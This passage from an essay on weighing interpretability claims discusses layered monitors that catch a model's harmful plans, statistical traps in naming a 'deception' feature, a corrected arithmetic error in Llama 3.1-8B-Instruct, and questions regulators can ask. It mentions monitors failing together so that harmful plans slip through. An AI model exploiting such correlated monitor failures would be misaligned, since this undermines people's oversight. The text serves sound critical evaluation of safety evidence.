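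The three are more compatible than they look, because a tool can be too unreliable to depend on alone and still be worth having. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of a model's harmful plans. If it is the only safeguard, 100 of every 1,000 get through. If it works behind another check that also catches 90%, and the two fail independently, only about 10 get through. But if both fail on the same plans, 100 still get through. A company that advertises several layers of protection should therefore say whether anyone has tested them together.

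A writer's position also affects how much weight a claim deserves. Nanda's doubts carry some extra weight because he runs an interpretability team and has little to gain by playing down what the field can do. Amodei was arguing for more interpretability research, and he admits that his essay's history of the field reflects his personal experience at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. For a regulator, a chief executive's goal shows what the company hopes for and is much weaker evidence than a test result.

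### How the press reported it

TechCrunch covered Amodei's essay in 2025 under the headline "Anthropic CEO wants to open the black box of AI models by 2027". "Wants" correctly presents this as an aim, but "open the black box" is broader than Amodei's goal, because a tool could detect a problem without explaining how the model works. The article's opening paragraph gives the narrower goal correctly, so the headline misleads only people who read no further.

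The New York Times described *Scaling Monosemanticity* more carefully. Its headline, "A.I.'s Black Boxes Just Got a Little Less Mysterious", is about as strong as the evidence allows. The article also quotes Olah's view that the problem that had seemed scariest "no longer seems like a roadblock". The first half of his sentence mentions other challenges ahead, and without it the quotation would sound much closer to the firm's claim.

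### Why a striking finding can be weak evidence

Suppose a company announces that it has found the feature for deception inside its model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives statistical reasons for caution. Attribution methods, sparse autoencoders and even experiments that alter a network's activity can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper recommends treating an explanation as an estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives.

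A search through enough features can turn up a perfect match by chance. Suppose researchers have ten honest and ten deceptive transcripts and look through a million features for one that is active in exactly the deceptive ones. A feature that switched on at random in half of all transcripts would have a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of matching all 20, or about one in a million. With a million such features, the researchers should expect about one perfect match even if no feature has anything to do with deception. Real features don't behave like coin flips, but researchers should still pick the feature first and then test it on new transcripts. A random feature that matched the first 20 by luck would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten new ones.

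A feature can also pass that test and have the wrong name. If all the deceptive transcripts are about money and none of the honest ones are, a feature for money will separate the two groups as well as a feature for deception would, and new transcripts from the same source will seem to confirm the wrong name. To tell whether the feature tracks deception or money, the researchers need honest transcripts about money and deceptive ones about something else.

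Casado's sentence can't be tested this way because it doesn't refer to a finding. A regulator who receives a claim that can be, like the one about deception, should ask which alternatives the company ruled out.

### The opposite error

People who reject the firm's claim sometimes go too far and say nobody knows anything about what happens inside AI models. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question in their title with "No", but then describe an impressive counterexample.

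Language models used to answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce looked for the parts of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, that were most active when it made this mistake. Some of these parts usually responded to dates, the 9/11 attacks or Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 as a date or a verse. When the researchers suppressed the activity for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer.

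That tells us something about the inside of a model, but one corrected answer is limited evidence. A checker would want to know whether suppressing the same number of randomly chosen parts also fixes the mistake, and whether the change helps with other pairs of numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that such a success explains little. They point out that the same mistake would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program, and that knowing roughly what millions of parts respond to is not the same as fully understanding one of them.

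They also estimate that interpretability is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th as far along as it needs to be, and that researchers have less than a thousandth of the understanding that its engineers had of the chess computer Deep Blue. They call the first figure a guess and say they didn't calculate the second. A news story reporting that "scientists understand less than 0.1% of AI" would present a figure of speech as a measurement.

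Nobody could write by hand the procedure that a large language model uses to hold a conversation. This is a stronger argument for the sceptical view, and it shows that understanding is far from complete. But it doesn't rule out partial understanding, since a mechanic can find a faulty part in an engine without being able to design an engine.

Too little trust in interpretability can also do harm. An official who believes that researchers know nothing about how models work might refuse to fund monitors that catch some problems, or dismiss a well-tested warning about a particular model.

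### Questions to put to a claim

Someone who has to act on a safety or policy claim about interpretability can ask:

1. What exactly did the original document say, on what date, and who wrote it? If several documents make the claim, did one text supply them all?
2. Which research does it rest on? If the claim names none, ask its author for the paper or test result before giving it any weight.
3. Did that research exist when someone made the claim, and did it study a model like the one in question?
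4. Does the claim describe a goal, a forecast or something that researchers have already measured?
5. What did the researchers find: names for some parts of a model, a cause of one behaviour, or a reliable way to detect a problem? How often does the method miss the problem or raise a false alarm?
6. Would the method have given a similar result on a network with random weights, or on randomly chosen parts of the same network?
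7. Have independent specialists responded, and has anyone who signed or made the claim withdrawn it?
8. Which part of the decision depends on the claim, and would the decision change if it were false?
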